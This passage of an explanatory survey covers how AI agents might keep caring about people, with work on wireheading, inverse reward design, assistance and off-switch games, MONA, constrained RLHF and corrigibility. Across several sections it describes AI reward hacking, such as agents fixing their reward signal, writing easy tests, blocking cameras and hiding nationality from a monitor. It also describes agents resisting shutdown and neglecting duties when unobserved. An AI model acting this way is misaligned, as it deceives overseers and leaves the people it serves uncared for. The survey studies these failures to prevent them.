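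Approval reward starts with real encounters. If Zoe is paying attention to me and seems pleased, I feel good. According to *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), the reward then generalises to times when Zoe is absent and I imagine what she would think. Byrnes considers this the main source of pride and of people's wishes about their own desires. Unlike a reward based on behaviour, my reward function can respond to thoughts that Zoe can't read, so wanting something she would despise may feel bad even if I never act on it.

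### Why concern might last

An agent that gets a punishing signal only when it sees a friend suffer has a reason to close its eyes. Suppose that seeing her in pain brings a reward of −10, while knowing that she is in pain somewhere else brings 0. At first the agent might rate both situations at −10 because they are similar. But each time it thinks of her distant pain, it receives 0 and moves its estimate for that situation a tenth of the way towards 0. After 22 updates, the estimate has risen from −10 to about −1. The agent has learned, correctly, that pain it doesn't see hardly affects its reward.

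Byrnes's proposed solution is that the brain generalises before it issues the reward. The circuit that learned to respond to a friend's pained face also responds to the thought of her pain, which makes the steering part of the brain send a real punishing signal of, say, −6. The agent's estimate then settles near −6 instead of fading to zero. His example is a spider that remains frightening after it has crawled out of sight.

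The predicting circuit's response might also fade if the circuit learned from every thought. In Byrnes's account of the spider, the circuit learns only while the brain is attending to what the eyes see, so imagining a spider can set it off without training it to treat imagined spiders as harmless.

### How much of this is conjecture?

Byrnes says that his confidence falls as the argument proceeds. He calls the division into innate detectors and predicting circuits "rock-solid in my mind". He is fairly confident about the roles of attention and brief empathetic simulation, but describes the specific social circuits he proposes as speculative and "oversimplified at best". He doesn't know where the signal for thinking of a person is, but guesses that it is in the hypothalamus. The third version of his preprint, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), is still subtitled "a sketch".

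An Asterisk article by a researcher sympathetic to the theory calls it "far from validated in its details" and reviews some supporting evidence. A disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had put most of its specific instructions there. Other studies in mice found hypothalamic circuits for loneliness and mating. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons signal how closely each note matches a remembered song, so a brain can produce reward by comparing its own behaviour with something it has learned. These findings make a complex, partly innate reward system plausible, but none of the studies tested whether people have a circuit for sympathy or approval.

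### Learning an inner reward from a caregiver

In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) used a simulation to test a simpler way for approval to keep affecting behaviour after the person who gives it leaves. They trained an agent in a small grid with a green square and a few obstacles. The agent loses 0.045 points for moving forward and gets 0.4 points from a caregiver for reaching the square. The caregiver leaves after 6,000 episodes.

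An ordinary agent soon stops going to the square. While the caregiver is there, a trip to a square four moves away earns 0.4 − 0.18 = 0.22 points, ignoring discounting. Once she has gone, the trip loses 0.18 points, so the agent does better by staying put.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner gave a second agent an extra network, which learns to predict the caregiver's reward from the situation and the agent's action. When she leaves, the network's prediction replaces her reward:

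U = reward from the environment + caregiver's reward if present, or predicted reward if absent.

This agent kept reaching the square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed. The inner reward also helped it learn a harder task. After training with one obstacle, it practised with five and received only its own predicted reward. It did significantly better than an agent that had stopped learning, and about as well as one the caregiver kept rewarding.

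In another version, a boulder blocks a second agent's path to its goal. The caregiver rewards the first agent when the second reaches its goal, so the first learns to move the boulder. After the caregiver left, an agent with the inner reward kept helping in new layouts, while an agent without it stopped. Yoshida and Man wrote concern for a partner into their agent's reward, whereas here the agent learned it from the caregiver's approval.

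The method works because the agent treats the caregiver's absence as missing information. The care-home robot instead treated every unnoticed lapse as unpenalised. If it had learned an inner reward only from its daytime shifts and kept using it at night, it would turn the resident. But someone would have to tell the robot when nobody was watching, just as Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's program signals this to their agent. If a nurse were present but looking the wrong way, the robot would still learn that neglect is acceptable.

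The inner reward is also a proxy. When the researchers trained the network on a twelfth of the data, the agent learned to go in loops, collecting more and more inner reward while reaching the square less often. More experience with the caregiver sharply reduced the network's errors, but it wouldn't help if the caregiver rewarded the wrong thing. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that an agent praised for moving the boulder might learn to treat moving boulders as the goal.

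### Who counts as a person?

Reinforcement learning agents won't have sympathy or approval reward unless programmers build them in, and Byrnes says nobody yet knows how to do this. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes (2026) considers what could go wrong if somebody built them into an AI that learned like a brain and could become powerful enough to overrule humanity.

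Such an AI might feel sympathy for too few beings or for too many. It could be as indifferent to people as most people are to bacteria, or it could spend resources that people need on the welfare of teddy bears. Which beings a person cares about can also change. Someone who regards bees as little machines may start to care about them after reading a blog post or because her friends do.

Pessimists argue that whom people sympathise with changes partly for bad reasons. Sympathy is less painful when the sufferer seems less than a person, so an AI with sympathy reward would have the same incentive as a tired nurse to see its patients that way. Optimists can answer that engineers have more control over a machine than parents have over a child. Engineers already have good detectors for human faces and speech, and they could choose whose approval the AI cares about.

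These detectors should help the AI start with roughly the right boundary, but they are proxies too. A resident who can't speak and whose face is bandaged might not trigger them, while a talking doll might. Byrnes is inclined to tune the AI to care about people and not animals. That might be easier to build, but every animal's welfare would then depend on what people wanted for it.

### Would decency survive a large imbalance of power?

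Byrnes debates this question with himself, as a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist says that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, picturing himself caught and ashamed holds him back. A far more capable AI could find lies it could hardly imagine being caught in, and then nothing would hold it back. If it wanted admiration, it could alter people's brains to make them adore it. The pessimist adds that people with unchecked power over others often start behaving badly.

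The optimist replies that approval reward also produces pride, which doesn't depend on anybody finding out. Some people try to live up to a cartoon character, and they gain nothing by manipulating someone who doesn't exist. Byrnes notices that he worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind, yet is hardly bothered by annoying people with an opinion he is confident about. This suggests he cares more about being honest than about being liked. On power, the optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who in his view stayed fairly sane and humble through 30 years of it.

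The pessimist suspects that pride still depends on occasional contact with people who could object. The optimist hopes that an AI's designers could change whatever makes that contact necessary in humans. Byrnes concludes that some decent motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if they arise in the right way.

Byrnes compares two ways a man might come to take pride in knowing about wine. The man's friends may admire wine experts, or he may love wine himself and come to admire people who share that love. Byrnes thinks the first route would be dangerous for an AI, because approval rewards *seeming* honest just as much as being honest. He prefers the second, in which an AI that disliked confusion and enjoyed understanding things might come to take pride in telling the truth. He admits that he is unsure how this would work and that the idea may appeal to him because it describes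 his own temperament.

The evidence on both sides is thin. Most of it is introspection and anecdotes about people, none of whom has had anything like the power in question. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's agent kept its values after its caregiver left, but it had no way to deceive her or alter its inner reward. The pessimist's argument is sound for any motive that depends on fear of being found out. Whether pride is different depends on a mechanism that neuroscientists haven't identified.

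### Imposed bliss

Sympathy reward makes an agent want people to feel pleasure, whether or not they have chosen it. Byrnes expects that a powerful AI with only sympathy reward might strap everyone to tables with heroin drips, or replace humanity with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. People feel a weaker form of this desire when they are tempted to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink. They mostly don't do it, which Byrnes attributes to approval reward, which makes them want to respect other people's wishes.

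His pessimist expects sympathy to win in the end. An AI that wanted to bring about universal bliss and also follow social norms could do both by gradually changing the norms, perhaps without intending to. The optimist answers that an AI proud of respecting people would notice where its behaviour was leading and object. Human culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it, but a single powerful AI could look ahead.

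The optimist also argues that some intermediate strength of sympathy should be useful without taking over, since very weak sympathy does nothing and very strong sympathy overrides everything else. The pessimist accepts this with reservations but notes that nobody knows the right strength. Byrnes sides with the optimist to the extent that he no longer thinks the problem is unsolvable in principle.

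This argument is weaker than it looks, because the range of weights that work can vanish as the AI becomes more capable. Suppose that ordinary help gives a resident 10 points of felt welfare and loses the robot 1 point on its own task. The robot will help if it gives her welfare a weight above 0.1. As before, hiding the funeral invitation would raise Ann's felt welfare by 25 points and lose the robot 3 points on its task, but now it would also lose the robot 10 points in imagined disapproval. The robot will leave the invitation alone if the weight is below 13/25, or 0.52. Any weight between 0.1 and 0.52 gives good results in both cases.

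Now suppose the robot learns to produce 1,000 points of artificial bliss against Ann's wishes, at the same loss of 13 points. It would refrain only if its weight were below 0.013, but then it would no longer give ordinary help. At a weight just above 0.1, the imagined disapproval would have to exceed 97 points to protect her. A fixed balance that worked for a robot with human abilities would therefore fail here. The robot's aversion to overriding people would have to grow with the pleasure it could impose.

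## Can an agent treat its reward as evidence of what people want?

When the delivery robot's bumper sensor failed, the robot no longer lost points for pushing past a bystander, so it pushed past one. If it had instead treated the old penalty as evidence that its designer doesn't want people hurt, it would still have waited, because a failed sensor is no evidence that she has changed her mind.

Several research groups have designed agents that treat reward as evidence of what people want. Such an agent still maximises a number, but the number is its estimate of how good an outcome is by the standards of its designer or user. It can't observe those standards directly, so it learns about them partly from reward.

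### Removing the reason to corrupt the evidence

An agent that learns what people want may be able to influence its own learning so that it concludes they want something easy. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) illustrates this with a chess program, and the same numbers can be applied to the care home. The robot can keep a resident company, which is worth 0 to her, or leave her alone all afternoon. It thinks there is a two-thirds chance that she hates being alone (−1) and a one-third chance that she enjoys it (+1). Leaving her has an expected value of −1/3, so the robot should stay.

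Suppose the robot can also fix its reward signal at 1. If it leaves her alone and then observes a reward of 1, it can only conclude that she enjoys being alone. An agent that scores plans by what it will believe afterwards gives this plan a value of 1, so it leaves her and fixes the signal at 1. Everitt and Hutter prove that such an agent values every action exactly as an ordinary reinforcement learning agent does.

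In their remedy, a form of value reinforcement learning, the agent uses reward to learn a person's utility function (how much each situation is worth to her), but a constraint limits its actions. The constraint compares two beliefs. B(r | s) is the probability that the agent will observe reward r in situation s. C(r | s) is the probability that s is really worth r to the person, given what the agent knows about her so far. The agent may take an action only if, for every situation s that might follow and every reward r,

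B(r | s) = C(r | s).

If the robot leaves the resident and fixes the signal at 1, B assigns a reward of 1 a probability of 1, while C assigns it 1/3. The constraint rules out this action because the two probabilities differ. With an honest signal, both are 1/3, and the robot can still learn from the reward it gets. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't change your belief about whether there is milk, but seeing the milk should. They prove that, under the constraint, the agent ranks actions by their expected worth given its current beliefs about the person, so it gains nothing by corrupting the signal.

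They tested this in a toy model with 20 situations, which combined five states of the world with four kinds of signal: honest, reversed, stuck at −3 and stuck at 3. The agent could move to any situation and had ten candidate utility functions. An ordinary agent always chose a situation where the signal was stuck at 3. Under most settings, the constrained agent could choose only situations with an honest signal.

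The theory covers a single action followed by a single reward. The designer must also supply the starting beliefs in C, which Everitt and Hutter suggest calculating from situations where the designer knows the reward signal is accurate. Two such situations were enough in the toy model. The minimum number is the number of candidate utility functions divided by the number of possible rewards, so a million candidates and seven rewards would require over 140,000 situations.

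They also assume that the signal is reliable unless the agent deliberately corrupts it. This isn't true in the care home, where staff notice only 2% of the turns the robot skips at night. The robot would take their silence as reliable evidence that the resident doesn't need turning.

### A terrain the designer never considered

A designer writes a reward function with particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the function as good evidence of what she wants in those situations but poor evidence of what she wants in others. In the paper's example, an engineer rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and keeping off the grass but never thinks of lava, so the robot may drive through lava if it takes the function literally.

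Inverse Reward Design assumes that a designer is more likely to write a particular reward function if it makes the robot behave well, by her standards, in the situations she designed it for. The robot can then use Bayes' rule to infer from the function what she probably wants.

Suppose the delivery robot's designer developed it on a site with paths and lawns, and wrote a penalty for grass but none for sand. The next site has a sandpit where small children play. The robot starts with a 50% probability that she wants it off the grass and a 10% probability that she would want it off the sand. A designer who wants the robot off the grass writes the grass penalty 88% of the time, and one who doesn't mind writes it by mistake 12% of the time. The first site had no sand, so a sand penalty would have made no difference there, and she leaves it out half the time whatever she thinks about sand. The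 probability of her writing this exact reward function is therefore 44% if she wants the robot off the grass and 6% if she doesn't mind.

| What the designer wants | Probability before | Chance of writing this function | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off the grass, sand is fine | 45% | 44% | 79% |
| Off the grass and off the sand | 5% | 44% | 9% |
| Grass and sand are both fine | 45% | 6% | 11% |
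| Grass is fine, off the sand | 5% | 6% | 1% |

The robot is now 88% sure about the grass, but the probability that she wants it off the sand is still 10%. Under a literal reading, that probability would have been zero.

Suppose a short cut through the sandpit gains the robot 5 points but loses it 30 if the designer objects, and the chance of an objection is 10%. The average result is 5 − 3 = 2, so a robot that maximises the average takes the short cut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that averaging ignores the uncertainty the robot has just estimated. Their robot instead chooses the route that does best under the worst plausible reward function. The short cut's worst case is 5 − 30 = −25, so the robot goes round the sandpit.

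In simulated grids, this robot entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally, even when it had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector. Both did worse when the reward depended on a program that had to label every square as dirt, grass or target. The program could mistake lava for the target, which misled the literal robot. The first robot had to infer what the designer wanted from the labels, which is harder than inferring it from the raw readings.

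Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava. The robot also needs something close to the true reward function among the candidates it considers. If it had assigned zero probability to the designer caring about sand, the calculation would have kept that probability at zero.

The assumption about designers is questionable too. According to *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the method assumes that the written reward leads to approximately optimal behaviour in the original environment. Over half of the experts in Booth and colleagues' study wrote rewards that did not meet this condition in a small grid. If there had been pedestrians at the first site, the robot would have taken the missing penalty as evidence that the designer didn't care about them. Inverse reward design is therefore much less help to people the designer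 overlooked than to people she never had to consider.

### Discounting uncertain rewards

Planning for the average and planning for the worst case are two ends of a scale. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, give a formula that covers the whole range for language models. Their reward model assigns a probability to each possible score r for an answer, and training uses

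adjusted reward = −β ln(average of e^(−r/β)).

An answer that is equally likely to deserve 10 points or 0 has an average score of 5. Its adjusted reward is 3.8 when β is 10 and 1.4 when β is 2, and approaches 0, the worst case, as β shrinks. Several earlier rules for combining the scores of different reward models are limits or approximations of this formula.

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides by the uncertainty instead. With the paper's settings, the agent ranks actions by

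average value / (1 + m + h),

where m is the disagreement among five estimates of the action's value and h is the disagreement among three simulated human raters, both measured as standard deviations. If m and h add up to 3, an action valued at 8 falls to 2 and loses to a certain 4. In a small grid with a tempting trap, this reduced visits to the trap from about 16 per episode to almost none.

The evidence is weak, however. Singha made one rater's scores noisier at the traps, so disagreement between raters marked the places the agent needed to avoid. The average true return improved from −19.8 to −4.0 but was still negative. For the largest grid, the paper reports 10 trap visits in one table and 274 in another. The formula also makes a harmful action look milder when the agent is less certain about it. A value of −8 with a total disagreement of 3 becomes −2, which ranks above a −4 with no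 disagreement. Singha's proof that uncertainty lowers an action's score covers only positive values.

For language models, *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) reports less reward hacking on three sets of preference data after giving unreliable rewards less influence in training. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares ways of estimating uncertainty in rewards, attributes that uncertainty to limited preference data. More data would reduce it but wouldn't reveal a mistake that all the raters share. For example, if every rater likes flattery, there is no disagreement to mark its reward as unreliable, so flattery keeps its full reward.

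### Helping with a goal that only the person knows

A robot that avoids everything it is unsure about won't be very useful, but it could ask someone instead. In an assistance game, a person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a goal that only the person knows. The robot starts with probabilities for the possible goals and updates them as it watches her. Since its reward depends on her real goal and not on her opinion of its work, it gains from watching her, asking questions and accepting corrections, but not from fooling her.

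Researchers had mostly solved assistance games with about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a building task based on the video game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person starts to build a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. Both gain 1 point for each correct change to a block and lose 1 for each incorrect change.

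An assistant trained with a standard learning algorithm built almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong. It did slightly better when the researchers rewarded it only for its own blocks. They warn that this reward could be dangerous, since the assistant might stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

In AssistanceZero, a neural network predicts the plan and the person's next move, and a separate search program uses these predictions to compare possible actions. The table gives results with a simulated person. In every case, the person and assistant together finished about 90% of the house.

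| Assistant | Share of the house it built | Person's building actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 |
| Trained to imitate an expert helper | 2.9% | 241 |
| AssistanceZero | 26% | 179 |

Real people also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when working alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. When someone removed a misplaced block, AssistanceZero often removed similar ones without further prompting. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't compare it with an assistant trained by full RLHF, which would have been hard to apply to this task.

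The assistant also needs a realistic model of the person. A simulated builder trained only to maximise reward finished 96% of the house in five minutes, whereas real people finished 42%, and it predicted their actions badly. The most useful model combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded sessions by five people, and it finished 44%. The usual assumption that people act almost optimally was badly wrong even for building toy houses, and it is probably less accurate still for someone who is ill, frightened or being polite.

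### When does the agent stop deferring?

Uncertainty about a person's goal can give an agent a reason to let her switch it off. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes the Off-Switch Game, in which a robot treats a person's decision to shut it down as evidence of what she wants. If she reaches for the switch, the robot was probably about to do something bad by her standards, so it does better to keep the switch working.

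Suppose the care-home robot plans to move a resident to another room. The move is worth 10 points if it suits her and −20 if it doesn't, and a nurse can stop it. The table shows the robot's expected value for going ahead regardless and for letting the nurse decide.

| Robot's confidence that the move is good | Goes ahead regardless | Nurse who is always right | Nurse who is wrong 10% of the time |
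|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 4.6 |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 7.9 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

When the nurse is fallible, the robot does better to ignore her once its confidence exceeds about 95%. This is also better for the resident on average if that confidence is justified, but otherwise the robot stops listening when it most needs correcting. Even when the nurse is perfect, the benefit of waiting falls to 0.2 points at 99% confidence, so a short delay could outweigh it.

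*The Veto Variable* (2026) reviews other ways deference can fail. An agent that could get the same information elsewhere might disable its off switch and find out what the person wants before deciding. An agent with wrong initial beliefs about the person's values or rationality may resist correction indefinitely. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a result that even an agent with the right goals may resist shutdown if it has private information. For example, the robot might have seen a leak in the resident's current room and judge that the nurse would stop the move only because she hasn't seen it.

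These results show that uncertainty alone is a poor guarantee that people can correct an agent, particularly since the agent becomes less uncertain as it learns. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead gives the agent a few separate utilities to guarantee that it accepts correction.

### Approving each step in advance

People can also judge an agent's steps before seeing the results. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the agent's reward for each step is whatever it earns immediately plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. Rewards from later steps don't count. Taping a picture over the camera was worth 90 points to the care-home robot because of the rewards that followed. Under MONA, the robot would earn only the staff's estimate of how useful the tape would be.

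The method targets multi-step reward hacking, where an agent combines several steps to get a high score that no single step would produce. Farquhar and colleagues tested it in three settings and compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning.

In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. The ordinary model learned to write easy tests that poor programs could pass. The MONA model got less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

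In the second experiment, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning nationality, then made a decision from the summary. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. The ordinary model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but warned that an English teacher with identical figures had little money left after expenses. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality missed this. The MONA model didn't use nationality and scored about as well as possible without it.

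The third was a small grid in which the ordinary agent blocked a camera to earn the same reward twice, but the MONA agent did not.

MONA's main disadvantage is that its agent won't learn a good strategy if the overseer can't see why it is good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move that experts first took for a blunder when the Go program AlphaGo played it. In early 2025 they didn't recommend MONA for the systems of the time, whose risks they considered limited. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step, such as a flattering answer.

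The overseer must not base approval on what happens later. When the researchers scored each loan summary by letting a fixed copy of the model make the decision, the model learned to influence that copy through the tone of its summaries, and the hidden discrimination returned. Approval also passes the overseer's values to the agent. A nurse who thinks watching films would be better for Ann than going to her sister's funeral might approve of hiding the invitation.

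### Whose wants?

The Minecraft assistant helped one person build one house, but the robot in the care home may have to choose between people. Suppose Ann would gain 3 points from having the radio on and Ben would lose 5. If Ben counts w times as much as Ann, the robot should turn the radio on when 3 is greater than 5w, which means when w is below 0.6. Watching Ann and Ben may show how much each of them cares about the radio, but it won't reveal w. Somebody has to choose w, just as a designer must when combining several people's rewards into one function.

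In an assistance game, the designer also chooses whose goal the machine shares. If it shares only Ann's, Ben's sleep counts only as far as Ann cares about it. Similarly, if a delivery robot has learned only its customer's wishes, even perfectly, the interests of a bystander on the pavement count only as far as the customer cares about them.

Even one person may not have a utility function to learn. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that being unsure which function someone has is different from being unsure whether they have one. If Ann's privacy and safety can't be measured on a common scale, a robot that keeps trying to estimate how much of one she would trade for the other may become confident in a number it invented. It can reasonably ask her about a particular choice, but her answer may not apply to the next one.

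### Is the learned objective a moral representation?

By the definition used so far, a moral representation must be able to stay the same while the agent's estimate of reward changes. In value reinforcement learning, the agent's beliefs about a person's utility function meet this definition. If the robot learns that its bumper has failed, it expects a different reward for hitting someone, but its belief about how bad that is stays the same. AssistanceZero meets the definition less clearly, because its separate outputs for the person's goal and for future reward share an underlying network, and training one may alter the other. MONA and the discounting methods don't require a moral representation.

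These agents represent people's wants, which may not include any moral norms. If Ann wants to know what is in Ben's letters, an accurate model of her goal includes that wish. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* also distinguishes a preference from a mandate. Ann might be glad that the robot opened her post and found the invitation, even though she had never given it permission.

An agent can know what someone wants without having a motive to help her, just as a fraudster may know exactly what his victim wants. In value reinforcement learning and inverse reward design, the designer supplies the motive by writing a planning rule that maximises the learned objective. In AssistanceZero, the motive comes from training with a scalar reward. The simulator had the plan of every house, so it could score each block correctly, but nobody has such a plan for a resident's life. For language models, Laidlaw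 and colleagues suggest that another model could judge whether the assistant has completed a task written out in advance, but that model's score would also be a proxy.

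## Do several separate signals work better than one?

If Ann wants the radio on and Ben wants it off, an agent that knows both wishes still needs a rule for choosing between them. Most of the agents described so far used a weighted sum, with the weights fixed before training. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the agent instead receives a list of rewards, such as one for its task, one for Ann and one for Ben, and estimates the future total of each separately. It can still combine these estimates in a weighted sum, which researchers call scalarisation, or it can apply a limit on harm, an order of priority, or a preference for whoever is doing worst.

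### What a weighted sum never chooses

In the earlier example, a robot can give Ann 10 points and Ben nothing, give Ben 10 and Ann nothing, or give them 4 each. It can also toss a coin to choose between the first two policies. The table shows the scores of all four policies under four rules.

| Policy | Equal weights | Ann 70%, Ben 30% | Lower of the two expected totals | Expected value of the lower total |
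|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann gets 10 | 5 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben gets 10 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| They get 4 each | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Coin toss | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

As before, no weighted sum picks the option that gives Ann and Ben 4 each. If a designer adjusts the weights to find a compromise, the robot switches abruptly from favouring Ben to favouring Ann. An agent with separate estimates for Ann and Ben can compare the lower estimate for each option and choose 4 each.

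The coin toss makes this less clear, because it looks better than equal shares before the toss and worse after it. If the points stand for treats, both might prefer the toss, but if they stand for meals, the loser goes hungry. How often the robot tosses also matters. Over 100 daily tosses, the less lucky person will on average collect about 460 points, compared with 400 from equal shares, so even someone who judges fairness by the final totals could favour tossing, but someone who thinks each day's meal matters by itself would not.

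### Keeping harm below a limit

In constrained training, the agent maximises one objective while keeping another within a limit. Dai and colleagues applied this to language models in 2023 with Safe RLHF. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) explains, they collected people's judgements of helpfulness separately from their judgements of harm. The helpfulness judgements train a reward model, and the harm judgements train a cost model. Training the language model then aims to maximise the average reward while keeping the average cost at or below a set limit.

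*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives the quantity that training actually maximises, the average of

r − λ(c − d),

where the multiplier λ (lambda) changes during training. When average harm is above the limit, λ rises, and harm counts for more in the next update.

Suppose a health adviser can give blunt answers, with a helpfulness of 10 and a harm of 3, or cautious ones, with a helpfulness of 6 and no harm. The limit on average harm is 1. When λ, the penalty per unit of harm, is 0, blunt answers score higher. The model gives them and exceeds the limit, so λ rises. Once λ passes 4/3, cautious answers score higher. The best policy within the limit is to answer bluntly one time in three, which gives an average harm of exactly 1 and helpfulness of about 7.3.

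At every point in training, the model is still maximising a weighted sum. The developer chooses how much harm to allow, and training finds the weight. This is an advantage when people can agree on a tolerable amount of harm more easily than on how heavily to weight it.

However, the limit applies to the average, and a third of the users in this example get an answer three times as harmful as the limit. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) also defines costs so that they can be negative, which means an especially safe answer to one person can offset a harmful answer to another.

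This limit also violates the independence axiom, since blunt answers alone break the limit but a mix with enough cautious ones does not. Shakerinava and colleagues cite *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* for the result that constrained problems can also violate continuity, and they attribute the need to randomise to both violations. Violating an axiom isn't necessarily a moral fault. A limit on total pollution has the same structure and makes sense because it doesn't matter which factory emitted the smoke. Such a limit makes less sense for injuries, because whether the model may hurt one person would depend on how safely it treated everyone else.

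Several later methods change the limit or how it is enforced. Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the finished model keeps to its limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* introduces HC-RLHF, which adds a guarantee that holds with high probability. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), RAD constrains the whole distribution of harm instead of its average, which should make it harder to hide a few severe cases among many mild ones. Simpler methods are attractive because Safe RLHF has to train three models. SafeDPO replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning, and the method proposed in the 2026 paper leaves the model unchanged and adjusts the balance while the model is writing an answer.

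*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests whether its version of the rising multiplier stabilises, using a 70-million-parameter language model and 7-billion-parameter judges of helpfulness and harm. A chat assistant is far larger than that language model and may be better at finding harmful responses that the judge misses.

### Thresholds and priorities

Under a strict order of priority, the delivery van described earlier would give up a day's work to reduce a risk by a billionth. A threshold prevents this by treating all options that meet it as tied, so that the next priority decides between them. Suppose the care-home robot has three possible routines.

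| Routine | Daily risk that a resident falls | Useful work |
|---|---|---|
| Stay beside the residents | 0.5% | 10 |
| Check on them often | 0.9% | 30 |
| Check on them rarely | 2% | 50 |

A robot that puts safety strictly first stays beside the residents. Under a threshold rule that treats any risk up to 1% as equally safe, the first two routines tie, and the robot checks on residents often because that gets more work done. A 1% limit on risk would lead to the same choice. If every routine is above 1%, none satisfies the limit, but the threshold rule still picks the safest one.

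In their 2021 workshop paper *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas object that a designer may not know where to set the threshold, and that a priority that disappears at the threshold may not match what people value. The robot in the table, for example, wouldn't give up even a second of work to reduce the risk from 0.9% to 0.1%.

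An order of priority also works better for ranking rules than for ranking people. It is plausible to rank "don't injure anyone" above "do your job". But if Ann's comfort ranks above Ben's, Ben's comfort matters only when two plans are equally good for Ann, and nothing about Ann or Ben justifies putting either of them first.

### Helping whichever objective is doing worst

Soft maximin is an alternative without thresholds or ranks. A maximin rule looks only at the lowest value on the list. Smith and colleagues soften it by transforming each value before adding them up, so that low values count for more but high ones still count. The version they favour uses

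f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is above 0, and f(x) = 1 − e^(−x) otherwise.

Under this rule, giving Ann and Ben 4 points each scores 3.22 and giving one of them 10 points scores 2.40, so the robot chooses equal shares. The coin toss scores 3.58 if the robot transforms the expected totals of 5 and 5, but only 2.40 if it transforms the points each person ends up with. Smith and colleagues apply the transformation to expected totals, so their agents judge fairness before the toss, whether or not the designer intended that.

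Losses count more than gains of the same size. A loss of 1 point on one objective takes a gain of 4.6 points on another to offset it, a loss of 2 takes a gain of 594, and a loss of 3 takes a gain of about 194 million. These figures depend on the units. If the designer divides every value by 10, a gain of only 4.2 original points offsets a loss of 3 original points.

Smith and colleagues compared four such functions with a thresholded rule in four small grid worlds. In one world, the agent had to deliver bottles without dropping any, and in another it had to cross a room without leaving doors open. It received one reward for the task and another for avoiding side effects. The researchers ran each world nine times, once with the original rewards and eight times with one of the two rewards multiplied by 0.01, 0.1, 10 or 100.

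All the agents eventually learned the tasks about equally well, and differed mainly in how many mistakes they made while learning. No method was clearly best. In the breakable-bottles task, the favoured function averaged 5.6 during training, compared with 2.6 for the thresholded rule. Multiplying the task reward by 100 hardly changed the favoured function's score, but multiplying the side-effect reward by 100 reduced it to −4.3, below the thresholded rule's −0.2. Choosing the reward units was therefore a practical problem even with two objectives on a small grid.

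Adding objectives also creates a problem that Smith and colleagues call decision paralysis. If each action has a 10% chance of harming each of 20 objectives, only 12% of actions will harm none of them. An agent that refuses to let any objective fall below zero will therefore usually do nothing. They suggest that the agent should ask a person for help when the soft rule blocks an action it would have taken under a plain sum and no other plan is available.

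### Five ranked utilities for accepting correction

Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* uses ranked objectives for the narrower purpose of making an agent corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or switch it off. The agent has five utilities, which Nayebi calls heads. The example weights in the table satisfy his conditions as long as any harmful step loses at least half a point on caution.

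| Utility | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | 1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or shutting itself down | 73 |
| Access to the off switch | Minus any change in the chance that the switch works | 50 |
| Truthfulness | 1 if every message is true, otherwise −1 | 42 |
| Caution | Minus the average change in a set of other measures, such as whether the power supply works | 41 |
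| The task | Between −10 and 10 | 1 |

The agent loses 2 × 73 = 146 points if it acts without approval. It could gain at most 84 + 41 + 20 = 145 points in return on truthfulness, caution and the task, so it waits. Nayebi proves that, with suitable gaps between the weights, the best policy in a one-round game always waits for approval, keeps the switch working, tells the truth, avoids irreversible steps, and pursues the task only within those bounds.

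This utility is a weighted sum, although Nayebi calls it lexicographic, and it works because the task reward has a known maximum. He also proves that no single scalar reward can make an agent corrigible in every environment where being switched off earns nothing, tampering earns more than twice the best honest reward, and catastrophes earn positive reward. An agent that maximises such a reward will obviously misbehave. The five utilities do better because they cover deference and honesty, which the other reward left out, and adding them into one number does no harm.

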